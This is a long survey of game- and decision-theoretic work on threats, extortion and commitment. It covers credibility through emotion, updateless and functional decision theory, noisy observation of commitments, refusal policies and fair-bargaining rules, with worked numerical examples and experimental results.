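MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, argues that neither of Gauthier's theories justifies keeping any commitment that would be disadvantageous to keep. He calls this the reversion problem. In both theories, the rationality of an intention depends on how well it serves the agent's aims. Once the neighbour has helped with the harvest, the first farmer would serve his unchanged aims best by forming a new intention to cheat her, so under both theories he should do so. The neighbour can foresee this and won't help him.

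Gauthier suggested in correspondence that an agent who would revert doesn't have the most advantageous way of deliberating, because others would know that her commitments were empty. MacIntosh agrees, but thinks this only shows that the most advantageous way of deliberating must change her aims.

He also argues that Gauthier's later theory contradicts itself. Under that theory, an agent should do whatever will make her life go best, which might include having herself brainwashed into intending to retaliate, yet she must not have the intention that the brainwashing would produce. This objection is weaker, because Lewis's distinction between arranging to become irrational and later behaving irrationally seems to answer it.

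MacIntosh proposes that Alice change her desires. She now wants only money. She would do better if she also wanted to press the button on anyone who refused her when her threat had a real chance of succeeding, and wanted this more than she wanted $500. Pressing after such a refusal would then be the best way to get what she wanted. She wouldn't go back to her old desires at that point, because doing so would frustrate the new one. If she learned that no threat could ever have moved Bob, she would have no wish to punish him.

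MacIntosh compares this to hiring a hypnotist or taking a pill, but argues that a fully rational agent would need neither. He thinks her desires would change by themselves when that served her existing desires, much as beliefs change in response to evidence. This is hard to accept, because evidence changes a belief by bearing on whether it is true, whereas a million dollars doesn't make the toxin any more appealing. MacIntosh would reply that people whose desires don't respond are to that extent irrational. Kroon's *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* describes another view, that a rational agent cannot have senseless and destructive revenge as an end, because rationality may require more than serving whatever ends one has.

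If MacIntosh is right, Alice's threat would be credible because she no longer preferred to back down, not because of her intention alone. It would still be extortion, since she would want to harm Bob only because he had refused a demand.

### Anger and pride

Many people acquire such desires without reasoning their way to them. The economist Jack Hirshleifer argued in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) that anger and gratitude can make a person's threats and promises credible. An angry person will accept a loss to hurt someone who has wronged them, and a grateful person will accept one to reward someone who has helped. Both emotions depend on what the other party has done, so they can support a conditional commitment, which simple hatred of Bob could not.

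Robert Frank, also an economist, gave a similar account in *Passions within Reason* (1988). In one example, a thief wants a man's $200 briefcase. The owner could get it back by going to court, but would lose $300 in earnings. If the thief knows that the owner cares only about money, he can steal the briefcase safely. If he knows that the owner would be angry enough to go to court anyway, he will probably leave it alone. The owner's temper therefore saves him money as long as people know about it, even though he would lose money if he had to act on it.

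Whether an emotion counts as a commitment device depends on how it works. If rage made Alice hit the button before she could think, it would take away her option of backing down, as a machine would. Pride can work like a forfeit that no third party can waive, if backing down would be humiliating enough. Rage and pride would then both hold her to the threat in a way she cannot change by deliberating. Vengefulness is better described as a motive, because a vengeful person may think calmly about pressing the button and conclude that revenge is worth $500.

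None of these emotions shows that a decision can bind the person who makes it. Lewis lists fear of uncontrolled rage among the ways to deter someone without raising the paradox. Anger may also suit victims better than extortionists. The man with the briefcase would be angry because someone had robbed him, whereas Alice would have to make herself angry at someone who had only refused to give in to her threat.

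### Choosing a policy before the facts are in

Decision theories are rules for choosing under uncertainty, and under some of them Alice would press without any anger or change of desire. Causal decision theory, the standard rule, evaluates each available act by the results it would cause, weighted by their probability given the agent's current beliefs.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates policies instead. A policy specifies how the agent will respond to each thing it might observe. The agent picks the policy with the best average result according to the beliefs it held before making any of those observations. It then follows that policy without recalculating as it makes observations.

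Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent chooses the output that would have the best results, counting every place where the same function determines what happens. If Bob predicts Alice by working through her reasoning, her decision about what to do after a refusal determines both what she does and what he expects. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version that chooses whole policies, which agrees with updateless decision theory in the button example.

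Suppose Bob knows Alice's policy before he answers. He may be someone who pays when he expects her to press, or someone who refuses regardless. The table gives Alice's final holdings.

| | Bob pays if he expects her to press | Bob refuses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens and would press | $11,000 | $9,500 |
| Alice threatens but would not press | $10,000 | $10,000 |

If Alice initially thinks Bob is 60 per cent likely to be the kind who pays, a policy of pressing leaves her with $10,400 on average, against $10,000 for not pressing, so she adopts it. When Bob refuses, she learns that he won't pay and that pressing will cost her $500 and gain her nothing. She should then stop according to causal decision theory, but still press according to the updateless and functional theories, which use her original estimate of 60 per cent to evaluate the policy. If that estimate had been below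 one third, the policy would have lost money on average and she would not have adopted it.

These verdicts match Gauthier's 1984 view, including the threshold of one third. But the reversion problem doesn't arise in the same way, because an updateless agent that reconsiders after the refusal repeats the same calculation with the same starting beliefs and gets the same answer. This makes the theory stable, but anyone who thinks it foolish to throw away $500 after learning that it will achieve nothing can still object.

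The answer also depends on how much Alice treats as known when she picks her policy. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an updateless agent might reason as if she were equally likely to be the target or the threatener. Suppose Alice and Bob reason so similarly that they would follow the same policy, and either might have ended up with the button. A successful threat only moves $1,000 from one to the other, so on average they gain nothing, while a failed threat costs them $10,500 in total. If there is any chance of a refusal, never making threats is therefore the better policy before the roles are known, and Alice should follow it even though she has the button. This argument does not apply if Bob's decisions are unrelated to hers.

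A causal decision theorist could see the advantage of deciding in the updateless way. Before threatening Bob, she would take a pill that made her decide that way, provided he could see that she had taken it and was likely enough to pay. The pill would be her commitment device. An agent that had always decided in the updateless way could make equally credible threats without the pill.

All these accounts assume that the other party can tell what kind of agent it is facing. Kavka supposes that the other side would see through a bluff, and MacIntosh that an enemy can see one's character. Gauthier restricts his argument to cases where sincerity works better than deception. In functional decision theory, Alice's policy affects Bob's answer only if his prediction depends on it. If he would expect her to back down whatever her policy was, pressing could only lose her money, and she should not press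 even according to the updateless theory. If he does know that she will press, he should pay whether or not she is rational.

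## What the other side must be able to observe

Alice's threat works only if Bob can tell that she is likely to carry it out. He might see her commit herself, for example by installing a machine that will press the button. He might recognize that she has a vengeful disposition. Or he might follow the reasoning she will use to decide, as he could if she were a computer program and he had a copy of the code. He can inspect a machine directly, but he has to infer vengefulness from her face or past behaviour.

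### Commitments that nobody sees

If Alice installs the machine in secret, Bob will refuse just as he would have without it, and the machine will ruin him and cost her $500 for nothing. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on this mistake. The Soviet Union has built a device that will destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country, but an American bomber gets through before the Soviet premier has announced the device.

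The other side can also learn of a commitment too late. Schelling imagines a society in which anyone who swears to an offer is absolutely bound by it. When people bargain face to face, whoever swears first wins. If they bargain by letter, however, an offer binds its author when he signs it, but the other party learns of it only when the letter arrives. A buyer may swear to pay no more than $16,000 for a house just as the seller swears to take no less than $19,000. The sale then fails, although both would have preferred any price in between to no sale.

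Staking your reputation on a demand commits you only if people outside the negotiation can also see the outcome. A union that vows never to accept less than $2 loses face by accepting $1.60 only if the settlement becomes public. Schelling notes that a party with no public of its own may therefore try to keep the other side's public out of the negotiation.

### A slightly unreliable report

The other side often has good but imperfect evidence of a commitment. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a small imperfection can make the commitment worthless.

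In his example, two firms sell the same product. The leader chooses a large or a normal output, and the follower then chooses a small or a normal one. Each cell gives the leader's profit first.

| | Follower: small output | Follower: normal output |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: large output | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader: normal output | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader earns 1 more from a normal output than from a large one, whatever the follower does. The follower does best with a small output if the leader's is large, and with a normal output if the leader's is normal. If they choose simultaneously, both therefore choose normal outputs and get 4 each. If the follower sees the leader's output before choosing, the leader does better with a large output, because the follower then chooses a small one and the leader gets 5.

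Now suppose the follower sees only a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong one time in a hundred. It is then no longer an equilibrium for the leader always to choose a large output and the follower to cut back. The follower would expect a large output, so it would treat a report of a normal output as a mistake and cut back anyway. The leader could then earn 6 instead of 5 by switching to a normal output.

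The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither firm randomizes, is for both firms to choose normal outputs and for the follower to ignore the report. This holds even if the report is wrong only one time in a million. The argument fails only when the report cannot be wrong, because then a follower who sees a normal output has to believe it.

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, object that the result depends on ignoring equilibria in which players randomize. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computes two of these for Bagwell's example with a report that is right 99 per cent of the time. In one, the leader chooses a large output 99 per cent of the time. A report of a normal output is then as likely to be false as true, so the follower is indifferent between cutting back and not. It always cuts back after a report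 of a large output, and 49 per cent of the time after a report of a normal one. Either output then earns the leader about 4.99 on average, almost as much as with perfect observation, so the leader is indifferent too.

In general, if the report is wrong with probability ε, the leader chooses a large output with probability 1 − ε, and the follower cuts back after a report of a normal output with probability

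(1 − 4ε) / (2 − 4ε).

Turocy finds that an equilibrium of this kind exists as long as the report is right at least three quarters of the time. In the other mixed equilibrium, the leader chooses a large output only 1 per cent of the time and earns barely more than 4.

It is not obvious which equilibrium rational players should expect. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory that selects the one with frequent commitment. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) shows that, unless payoffs happen to tie, the game with a little noise has an equilibrium outcome close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

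Oechssler and Schlag reach a less encouraging result in *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example* (1997). They assume that players learn or imitate one another, and find that most such processes can lead to the equilibrium in which both firms choose normal outputs. For a broad class of processes in finite populations, this is the only long-run outcome once the population exceeds 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the report is wrong. With a 1 per cent chance of error, that is a hundred players. Each firm would lose by changing what it does in this equilibrium, whereas in the mixed equilibrium both are indifferent and have no positive reason to keep to the exact probabilities.

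### What this means for a threat

Bagwell's argument applies to Alice's machine if the machine costs something. Suppose it costs $50, and Bob's information about whether she has one is wrong one time in a hundred. If he were certain that she had bought it, he would pay even when he received information that she hadn't, so she could skip buying it and save the $50. Therefore, no equilibrium exists in which she always buys it.

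However, there is a mixed equilibrium in which Alice buys the machine about 92 per cent of the time. Bob always pays when he hears that she has one, and pays about 95 per cent of the time when he hears that she doesn't. Alice makes about $949 on average, compared with $950 if Bob could observe perfectly. If the machine were free, she would lose nothing by installing it even when Bob was sure to pay, so the equilibrium in which she always has one would still exist despite the noise.

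The same problem arises if Bob can inspect the machine perfectly but has to pay a little to do so. If he is sure that Alice has one, he gains nothing by checking, and if he never checks, she has no reason to buy it. *The Fragility of Commitment* finds that in many standard games, even a small cost of observing leaves both sides with the payoffs they would get if the follower could see nothing. As with noise, this result doesn't always hold. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) lets the second mover pay for a more or less precise signal and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. Alice would still be wise to let Bob inspect her machine for free.

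### Do people reason this way?

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin, who played a game with the same structure as his and met a new opponent in every round. To create noise, each leader drew one of a hundred numbered chips from an urn, and certain numbers meant that the follower received a false report. The table shows how many leaders chose the equivalent of a large output.

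| Chance of a false report | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 per cent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 per cent | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 per cent, over ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

In the first round, far fewer leaders committed when one report in ten was false, which gives Bagwell some support. But these leaders committed more often with experience, and having one false report in a hundred never discouraged leaders much. Leaders who received only accurate reports sometimes stopped committing in later rounds, apparently because they were bored.

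The leaders were right to commit. Followers who received a report of a large output failed to give way in only 16 of 212 cases (7.5 per cent), compared with about 10 per cent under perfect observation. Followers treated the report as fact, and leaders learned that they did.

The results are close to van Damme and Hurkens's equilibrium, but the students may not have reasoned their way to it. In that equilibrium, followers should often disregard a report of a normal output, and there were too few such reports to test this well. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about how agents would behave if each knew that the other was perfectly rational. But it suggests that a human extortionist with a visible device need not worry that the victim will reason like Bagwell's follower.

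### Visible dispositions

Gauthier's and Frank's arguments require Bob to see a disposition, which is less tangible than a machine. In *Playing Fair* (1994) and other books, the game theorist Ken Binmore calls this the fallacy of the transparent disposition. He objects that it assumes people can bind themselves by an act of will and that others can read them well enough to know when they have. He doubts both assumptions. If people do have these abilities, a theorist should include them in the game as moves and ask how rational players would use them. Assuming that everyone can see everyone else's disposition replaces the original game with a different one.

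This objection is strong against any argument about what rationality alone requires. It is weaker against claims about particular agents, because whether Bob can read Alice is then a question of fact. In one version of Schelling's story, only the members of a certain cult regard "cross my heart" as binding. As long as everyone knows who belongs to the cult, only its members can commit themselves by saying it.

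Outsiders would gain by posing as members. Frank answers this kind of problem by arguing that some signs of emotion are hard to fake, and that they need not be perfectly reliable. Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), likewise assumed only that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

How much this helps an extortionist depends on how often vengeful and ordinary extortionists show the signs. Suppose that 2 per cent of extortionists are vengeful and would carry out the threat after any refusal. Of these, 60 per cent look vengeful, as do 10 per cent of the ordinary ones. If Alice looks vengeful, there is an 11 per cent chance that she is, which is just enough to make Bob pay. If she doesn't, he refuses. Vengeful extortionists then average $400 per threat, after the cost of punishing refusals, and ordinary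 ones average $100.

If the more successful kind multiplies, vengefulness will spread until about a fifth of extortionists are vengeful. Beyond that, a calm-looking extortionist is too likely to be vengeful for Bob to risk refusing, so he pays everyone and the vengeful lose their advantage. If ordinary extortionists learned to look vengeful as often as vengeful ones do, while vengeful ones were still rare, Bob would ignore faces and refuse everyone, so being vengeful would cost $500 per threat and gain nothing.

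### Which preferences evolve

Targets can evolve too. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied the general problem in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, randomly matched pairs from a large population play a game. They act on their preferences, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread, so a player who enjoys revenge can still be worse off for taking it. The model covers cases where players always observe an opponent's preferences, never observe them, or observe them with some probability in between.

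If preferences are always visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing the game would give the population more on average. Suppose, for example, that everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma defects and gets 1. A few newcomers appear who cooperate when they recognize each other and defect against everyone else. They get 1 against the majority, as everyone else does, and 3 against each other, so they spread, and mutual defection is not stable.

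If players cannot see each other's preferences, newcomers cannot recognize each other. A stable outcome must then be a Nash equilibrium of the game with its actual payoffs, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. For outcomes in pure strategies, these conclusions mostly hold when preferences are almost always or almost never visible. But even a very small chance of recognition can destabilize some inefficient equilibria.

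Visible preferences would not necessarily end extortion, because a successful threat moves money between players without destroying any. The efficiency result therefore rules out a population in which people regularly ruin each other, but leaves open whether targets pay or refuse.

### Plans that may leak

Halpern and Pass (2018), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, use "translucent" differently from Gauthier, to describe players who believe that a change of plan may leak. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing earns a firm a small reward *r* and costs the other a larger penalty *p*, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. But each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and believes that if it plans to sue, there is a probability ε that the other firm will find out and sue too. Planning to sue then gains *r* and costs ε*p* on average, so neither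 firm sues if ε*p* is greater than *r*. If the reward were $1 million and the penalty $50 million, a 3 per cent chance of a leak would be enough to deter both firms.

While Bob is deciding, the possibility of a leak could give Alice a reason to keep her plan to press. Suppose he will pay 98 per cent of the time if he thinks she means it, and never if he learns that she doesn't. Keeping the plan costs her $10 on average, because she will have to punish him 2 per cent of the time. Secretly dropping it saves that $10 but risks $980, so she should keep it if the chance of a leak is more than about 1 per cent. Once he has refused, however, a leak can no longer hurt her, so translucency gives her no reason to carry out the plan.

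Halpern and Pass also ask which strategies are compatible with every player being rational and each player believing that the others would stay rational even if that player changed strategy. The test for this is much more permissive than the usual one. It eliminates a strategy only if its best possible result is worse than the worst possible result of some alternative, and then repeats the comparison with the strategies that remain.

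A plan to press after a refusal passes the theory's test, because it could leave Alice with $11,000, while not pressing could leave her with only $10,000. Paying also passes, because it leaves Bob with $9,000, while refusing could leave him with nothing. But refusing and not pressing pass too, so the theory allows extortion without predicting it. The theory also allows players to be wrong about what will leak. In models of agents that read each other's programs, by contrast, every agent knows every other agent's program.

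### Refusing to look

If a threat works only when the target knows about it, the target may gain by not knowing. Schelling points out that a racketeer cannot sell protection to someone he can never find at home, and a kidnapper cannot expect a ransom if he has no way to reach the victim's family. He suggests a law that would immediately confine a kidnap victim's friends and relatives, though he admits it may be impractical. Kidnappers who knew of the law would have little hope of a ransom.

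Becoming unreachable, like locking his money away, helps Bob only if he does it, and Alice knows he has, before she sets her machine. If she thinks he is at home, she may set the machine anyway, so a secret refusal to listen is as useless and dangerous as a secret commitment.

A target can also limit what its representatives are allowed to discuss. Schelling describes two countries negotiating over tariffs on cheese and cars. One could demand better terms by threatening a punitive tariff on something else. If the other country's negotiators have no authority even to take notice of other goods, the first country has to hold the threat for another occasion.

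Poulsen and Roos (2009), in *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, tested whether people see the advantage of not looking. At the University of Copenhagen, 254 participants played a game in pairs for fifteen periods. Player A demanded a share of 100 points, and then player B made a demand. If the two demands exceeded 100 in total, both players got nothing.

If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99 points and leave B to choose between one point and none. If B doesn't see it, A loses this advantage, and an even split is the natural result. B should therefore refuse to look, as long as A learns of the refusal before making a demand.

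When A could see whether B had chosen to look, fewer than 40 per cent of B players refused to look at first, but more than 85 per cent refused by the end. The average refusal rate was 70.7 per cent, compared with 18.2 per cent when A could not see the choice, which suggests that the participants understood why being observed mattered. *Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) attributes the slow start to a habit of assuming that information is always good to have.

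Poulsen also reports that B players who visibly refused to look earned 46 points on average, while those who visibly chose to look earned 31. When A could not see the choice, A demanded about 60 whether or not B had looked. B players who looked then earned 34, while those who didn't earned only 21, because their demands were so often incompatible with A's. Player A also did worse, and together the two players collected only 45 of the 100 points.

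Ignorance can also help for a reason unrelated to commitment. In an experiment in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining* (Conrads and Irlenbusch, 2013), a proposer chose between two offers, one of which was always better for the proposer. Chance determined whether that offer was also better for the responder, who always knew whether it was and could reject it. When the experimenters kept this information from proposers, the proposers almost always got the offer they preferred.

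When proposers could choose to remain ignorant, doing so benefited them mainly if the responder was unsure whether their ignorance was deliberate. Schelling's argument requires the opposite, since a refusal to listen deters threats only if the threatener knows about it. The likely explanation for the experimental result is that people are more forgiving of someone who may not have known that an offer was unfair. An extortionist who cares only about money has no such feelings. If Alice knows that her demand won't reach Bob, it makes no difference to her whether he is avoiding her or has lost his phone.

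## How being predictable creates or removes bargaining power

Once Bob knows that Alice has committed herself, the outcome depends on how he responds to commitments. If Alice can predict his response, she can take it into account when she decides what to demand, or whether to threaten him at all.

### Agents that always adapt

A compliant agent always makes the best reply to the commitments it has learned of. If the other side has made a conditional commitment, the agent picks the action with the highest payoff for itself under that commitment, regardless of why the other side made it.

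Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses the word "consequentialists" for agents of this kind, which choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether someone's malicious behaviour produced their options. He calls them "cowards" because they conform to whatever incentives others set up, and "bullies" because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate. Both words describe the same trait. A compliant Bob pays because paying has become his best option, and in Alice's place he would set up the machine for the same reason.

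Compliant agents still refuse some threats. If Alice has only declared that she will press the button, Bob will refuse her demand because he knows that she would back down. He may also refuse a credible threat if giving in would invite more demands. Kokotajlo says that even a consequentialist will not hand over lunch money to a schoolyard bully if this would lead to much more bullying later. Such an agent gives in when the immediate loss from refusing outweighs everything else, either because the stakes are high or because its reputation matters little.

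A player who knows that their opponent is compliant can work out the opponent's best reply to each commitment, then make the commitment whose reply suits them most. In Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight gets 1 because a compliant opponent swerves, whereas committing to swerve gets −1 and the average when both drivers randomize is −0.1. In the button example, Alice can commit to a demand of $9,999 and a compliant Bob will pay it, as long as her machine is certain to work.

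Alice may be compliant too. If she knows that Bob has already bound himself to refuse, she expects to end up with $9,500 if she sets up the machine and $10,000 if she leaves him alone, so she leaves him alone. Bob's predictable defiance prevents the threat that predictable compliance would have invited.

A predictable agent can even lose money to someone who has no power to hurt it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He sends her a letter only if either the rumour is false and she will pay him $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the rumour is true and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

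Under evidential decision theory, she should choose the act that would be the best news about the world. That means paying, because people who pay after getting this letter never have termites. But paying has no effect on whether she has termites, and anyone who can predict that she reasons this way can collect $1,000 from her whenever her house has none. A causal reasoner would throw the letter away, so this weakness is different from giving in to threats that the other side can carry out.

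### How often the target has to give in

Alice will usually be unsure whether Bob is compliant. Suppose he pays with probability *c*. She gains $1,000 if he pays and loses $500 if he refuses, since her machine will press the button either way. Her threat is worth making only if

1,000*c* > 500(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must be above one third. In general, *c* must exceed the cost of carrying out the threat divided by the sum of that cost and the demand.

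This probability may be the share of compliant people in a population. If 40 per cent are compliant and Alice can't tell who they are, she gains $100 on average from each threat, so she threatens everyone. Compliant people lose $1,000 each and refusers lose everything. If only 30 per cent are compliant, she would lose $50 on average from each threat, so she threatens nobody, and compliant people are as safe as refusers.

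A refuser whom Alice cannot recognize therefore never does better than a compliant person in the same population. His refusal only helps keep the compliant share below one third, which protects everyone. *Factors of extortion scenarios* describes measures against extortion as a public goods problem, in which each person would like others to bear the burden. But if Alice can recognize refusers, she will leave them alone and threaten the rest.

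Retaliation raises the threshold, because a failed threat costs the threatener $2,500 if Bob is certain to press the button in Baumann's counterthreat. The threatener then needs 1,000*c* to exceed 2,500(1 − *c*), so *c* must be above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. Pressing the button would also cost Bob $1,000, which makes refusing slightly worse for him and lowers his critical risk from 10 per cent to about 9.

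If Alice raises her demand to $5,000, she again needs only a one-third chance that Bob will pay. But Bob would then be willing to pay only if he thought she was more than 45 per cent likely to press.

Baumann also considers a target who punishes the threat itself, even if the threatener never carries it out. If Bob used his button after every threat, Alice would lose $2,000 even when he paid her $1,000, so she could not profit from threatening him. But each use would cost Bob another $1,000 and gain him nothing in that encounter, so Alice has as much reason to doubt this policy as he has to doubt a bare threat from her.

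### The case for a refusal policy

A refusal policy is a fixed rule against giving in to threats, even when giving in would leave the victim better off in a particular case. Yudkowsky and Soares defend such a policy with an example they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it became public. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the victim will pay.

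Once the program is running, a causal decision theorist pays $1,000 to avoid losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and starts the program. A functional decision theorist compares what happens to agents that pay with what happens to agents that refuse. The blackmailer takes $1,000 from every agent that would pay and leaves alone those that would refuse, so the functional decision theorist refuses and loses nothing.

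A causal decision theorist can see this advantage too, and would pay for a way to bind herself to refusing before the blackmailer makes her prediction. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, argue that the chance to do this may come too late. In their "retro blackmail" problem, a researcher has a copy of an AI system's original code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million. After he obtains the code, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the system can rewrite itself to refuse.

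A system that follows causal decision theory declines the chance to change itself, because doing so now cannot affect a prediction based on its old code. If it is sure that the researcher expects it to pay, it expects the change to raise its loss from $100 million to $150 million, so it would pay up to $49 million to avoid changing. An updateless system recognizes that the researcher can work out from the old code what it will do with this opportunity, so it commits to refusing to pay. The researcher foresees this and never releases the virus. This is the best argument for a refusal policy over a commitment device, since the policy can protect an agent that had no chance to bind itself in time.

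The policy of refusing has exceptions. Suppose the mechanical blackmailer sometimes mistakes a refuser for someone who will pay. If she does this 0.09 per cent of the time, a refuser loses $900 on average, while someone who pays always loses $1,000. Functional decision theory then recommends refusing, even to an agent that has received the demand and knows the blackmailer has made a mistake. With an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average, so the theory recommends paying.

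In general, refusing is the better policy only if refusers receive threats much less often than payers do. The rate of threats against refusers, divided by the rate against payers, must be lower than the demand divided by the harm. That threshold is one tenth for Alice's demand and one thousandth in mechanical blackmail. When a small demand is backed by an enormous harm, even a small chance of misjudging who will threaten the target can therefore make refusing the worse policy.

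Yudkowsky and Soares expect some readers to find it odd that someone should lose $1,000,000 when she could still prevent the loss by paying $1,000. They reply that agents who would refuse to pay do better on average, because few of them ever face the choice. That is a good reason to become such an agent, but it will not persuade someone who agrees with Lewis that adopting a policy and carrying it out are separate acts, and that the first may be rational even when the second is not.

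### Threateners who do not adapt

The argument for refusing depends on the threatener responding to the target's policy. The mechanical blackmailer has a strong reason to do so, because a refusal costs her $1,000,000. If she threatened people without predicting their responses, she would profit only if more than 99.9 per cent of them paid. Alice needs only a third of her targets to pay, so she has much less reason to be selective.

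Baumann finds no obvious solution even when both sides can predict each other perfectly. If Bob is certain to refuse, Alice foresees this and leaves him alone. But Alice could equally be certain to carry out her threat, and then Bob foresees that and pays. The table shows the outcome of each pair of policies, with Alice's final holdings first.

| | Bob pays if threatened | Bob always refuses |
|---|---|---|
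| Alice threatens everyone | $11,000, $9,000 | $9,500, $0 |
| Alice threatens only people who will pay | $11,000, $9,000 | $10,000, $10,000 |

The numbers are the same as in the original game, where Alice planned either to press after a refusal or not to, so the same two equilibria reappear. In one, Alice is selective and Bob refuses, and in the other she threatens everyone and he pays.

There is some reason to favour the equilibrium in which Bob refuses. Whatever his policy is, Alice never does better by threatening everyone than by threatening selectively, and she does worse if he refuses. But if Bob would notice that she threatens everyone, and would pay because of it, she gains from that policy. Someone who defends refusal holds Bob's policy fixed and lets Alice adapt to it, but an extortionist can hold Alice's policy fixed and let Bob adapt.

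DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, thinks that people who confidently predict how AI systems will bargain often overlook that an agent adopting a refusal policy deliberately avoids basing it on what its opponent does, to avoid being exploited. He sees no reason to be confident that the opponent won't reason the same way. He still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, so his objection is to the confidence of the predictions.

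He also disputes that agents using theories such as functional decision theory will outcompete causal decision theorists. A causal decision theorist who expects to meet blackmailers can commit to refusing and get the same protection. Retro blackmail is an exception, because the agent can commit only after the blackmailer has its code. How much this exception matters depends on how often agents will face predictions based on code they can no longer change.

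A refuser also loses a lot if he is wrong about the threatener. Suppose that one extortionist in five threatens everyone and the others threaten only people they expect to pay. If Bob always paid, he would lose $1,000 to each extortionist he met. If he always refused, four out of five would leave him alone and the fifth would take everything he has, $10,000, so he would lose an average of $2,000 per extortionist. Refusing is better only if fewer than one in ten extortionists threaten people regardless of whether they will pay.

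### Which demands to refuse

A refusal policy must specify which demands count as threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) accepts that blackmailers would probably leave an AI system alone if they believed it would never pay, but argues that blackmail is hard to distinguish from ordinary bargaining. If two agents are dividing $100, one who insists on at least $80 seems close to a blackmailer, while one who asks for $50 seems reasonable. Like a blackmailer, a barista who won't hand over a latte for less than $3.95 withholds something until the customer meets a demand.

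Under the counterfactual test, neither the barista nor any other merchant is an extortionist. The test is less useful for judging the agent who insists on $80, because he would harm nobody by walking away but may be insisting only because he expects the other side to give in. To apply the test, Bob must also know what Alice would have done if no demand could succeed, and she has a strong incentive to mislead him about that.

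Kokotajlo worries that two AI systems could each resolve to punish bullies severely, then meet years later and end up at war because they define bullying slightly differently. For example, one thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain.

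The two standards can recommend very different divisions. Suppose two agents are dividing $100, and the second has no use for more than $50. Nash's solution gives them $50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first agent $66.67 and the second $33.33, so that each gets two thirds of its maximum. If each agent commits to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to $116.67, and they will fight, each believing that it is only resisting extortion.

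### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Bob could also give in often enough to avoid most of the damage, but not so often that others gain by threatening him. In *Ultimatum Game*, Yudkowsky (2016) works out a rule of this kind for a standard bargaining experiment. One player, the proposer, proposes how to split $10. The other, the responder, can accept the split or reject it, and if the responder rejects it, neither gets anything.

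Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share of $10, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A compliant responder accepts $1, so a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who predictably rejects anything less than $9 will get $9 from a compliant proposer. Refusing can therefore be used to exploit people as well as to defend against exploitation. And if a responder rejected everything below $5 while the proposer offered $4.99, honestly believing it was fair, they would lose the whole $10 over a one-cent difference.

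Yudkowsky's responder first decides what would be fair, say $5 each, and always accepts an offer of at least that much. If the proposer tries to keep a larger amount *k*, the responder accepts with a probability just below 5/*k*. The proposer then gets slightly less than $5 on average, so he gains nothing by being unfair. The table compares this rule with acceptance rates that Yudkowsky quotes from laboratory experiments.

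| Split (proposer, responder) | The rule accepts just under | Responder's average under the rule | People accept | Proposer's average with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6, $4 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7, $3 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8, $2 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9, $1 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish very unfair offers much more harshly than the rule prescribes. Yudkowsky suggests this may make sense if some responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept an offer of $3 with 70 per cent probability, giving the proposer $4.90 on average, while soft responders accept it 90 per cent of the time, giving him $6.30. If more than one responder in fourteen is soft, the proposer does better by offering $3 than by offering $5. The other responders would need to reject $3 more often to compensate.

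The idea goes back to Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which proposes accepting an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than under a fair one. Suppose a fair bargain would give each side 12 and failing to agree would give each 8. An agent should then reject a bargain that gives it 9 and its opponent 14. It can accept one that gives it 10 and its opponent 11, because its opponent has gained nothing by holding out for more than 12. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes the idea by giving every player in a game a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

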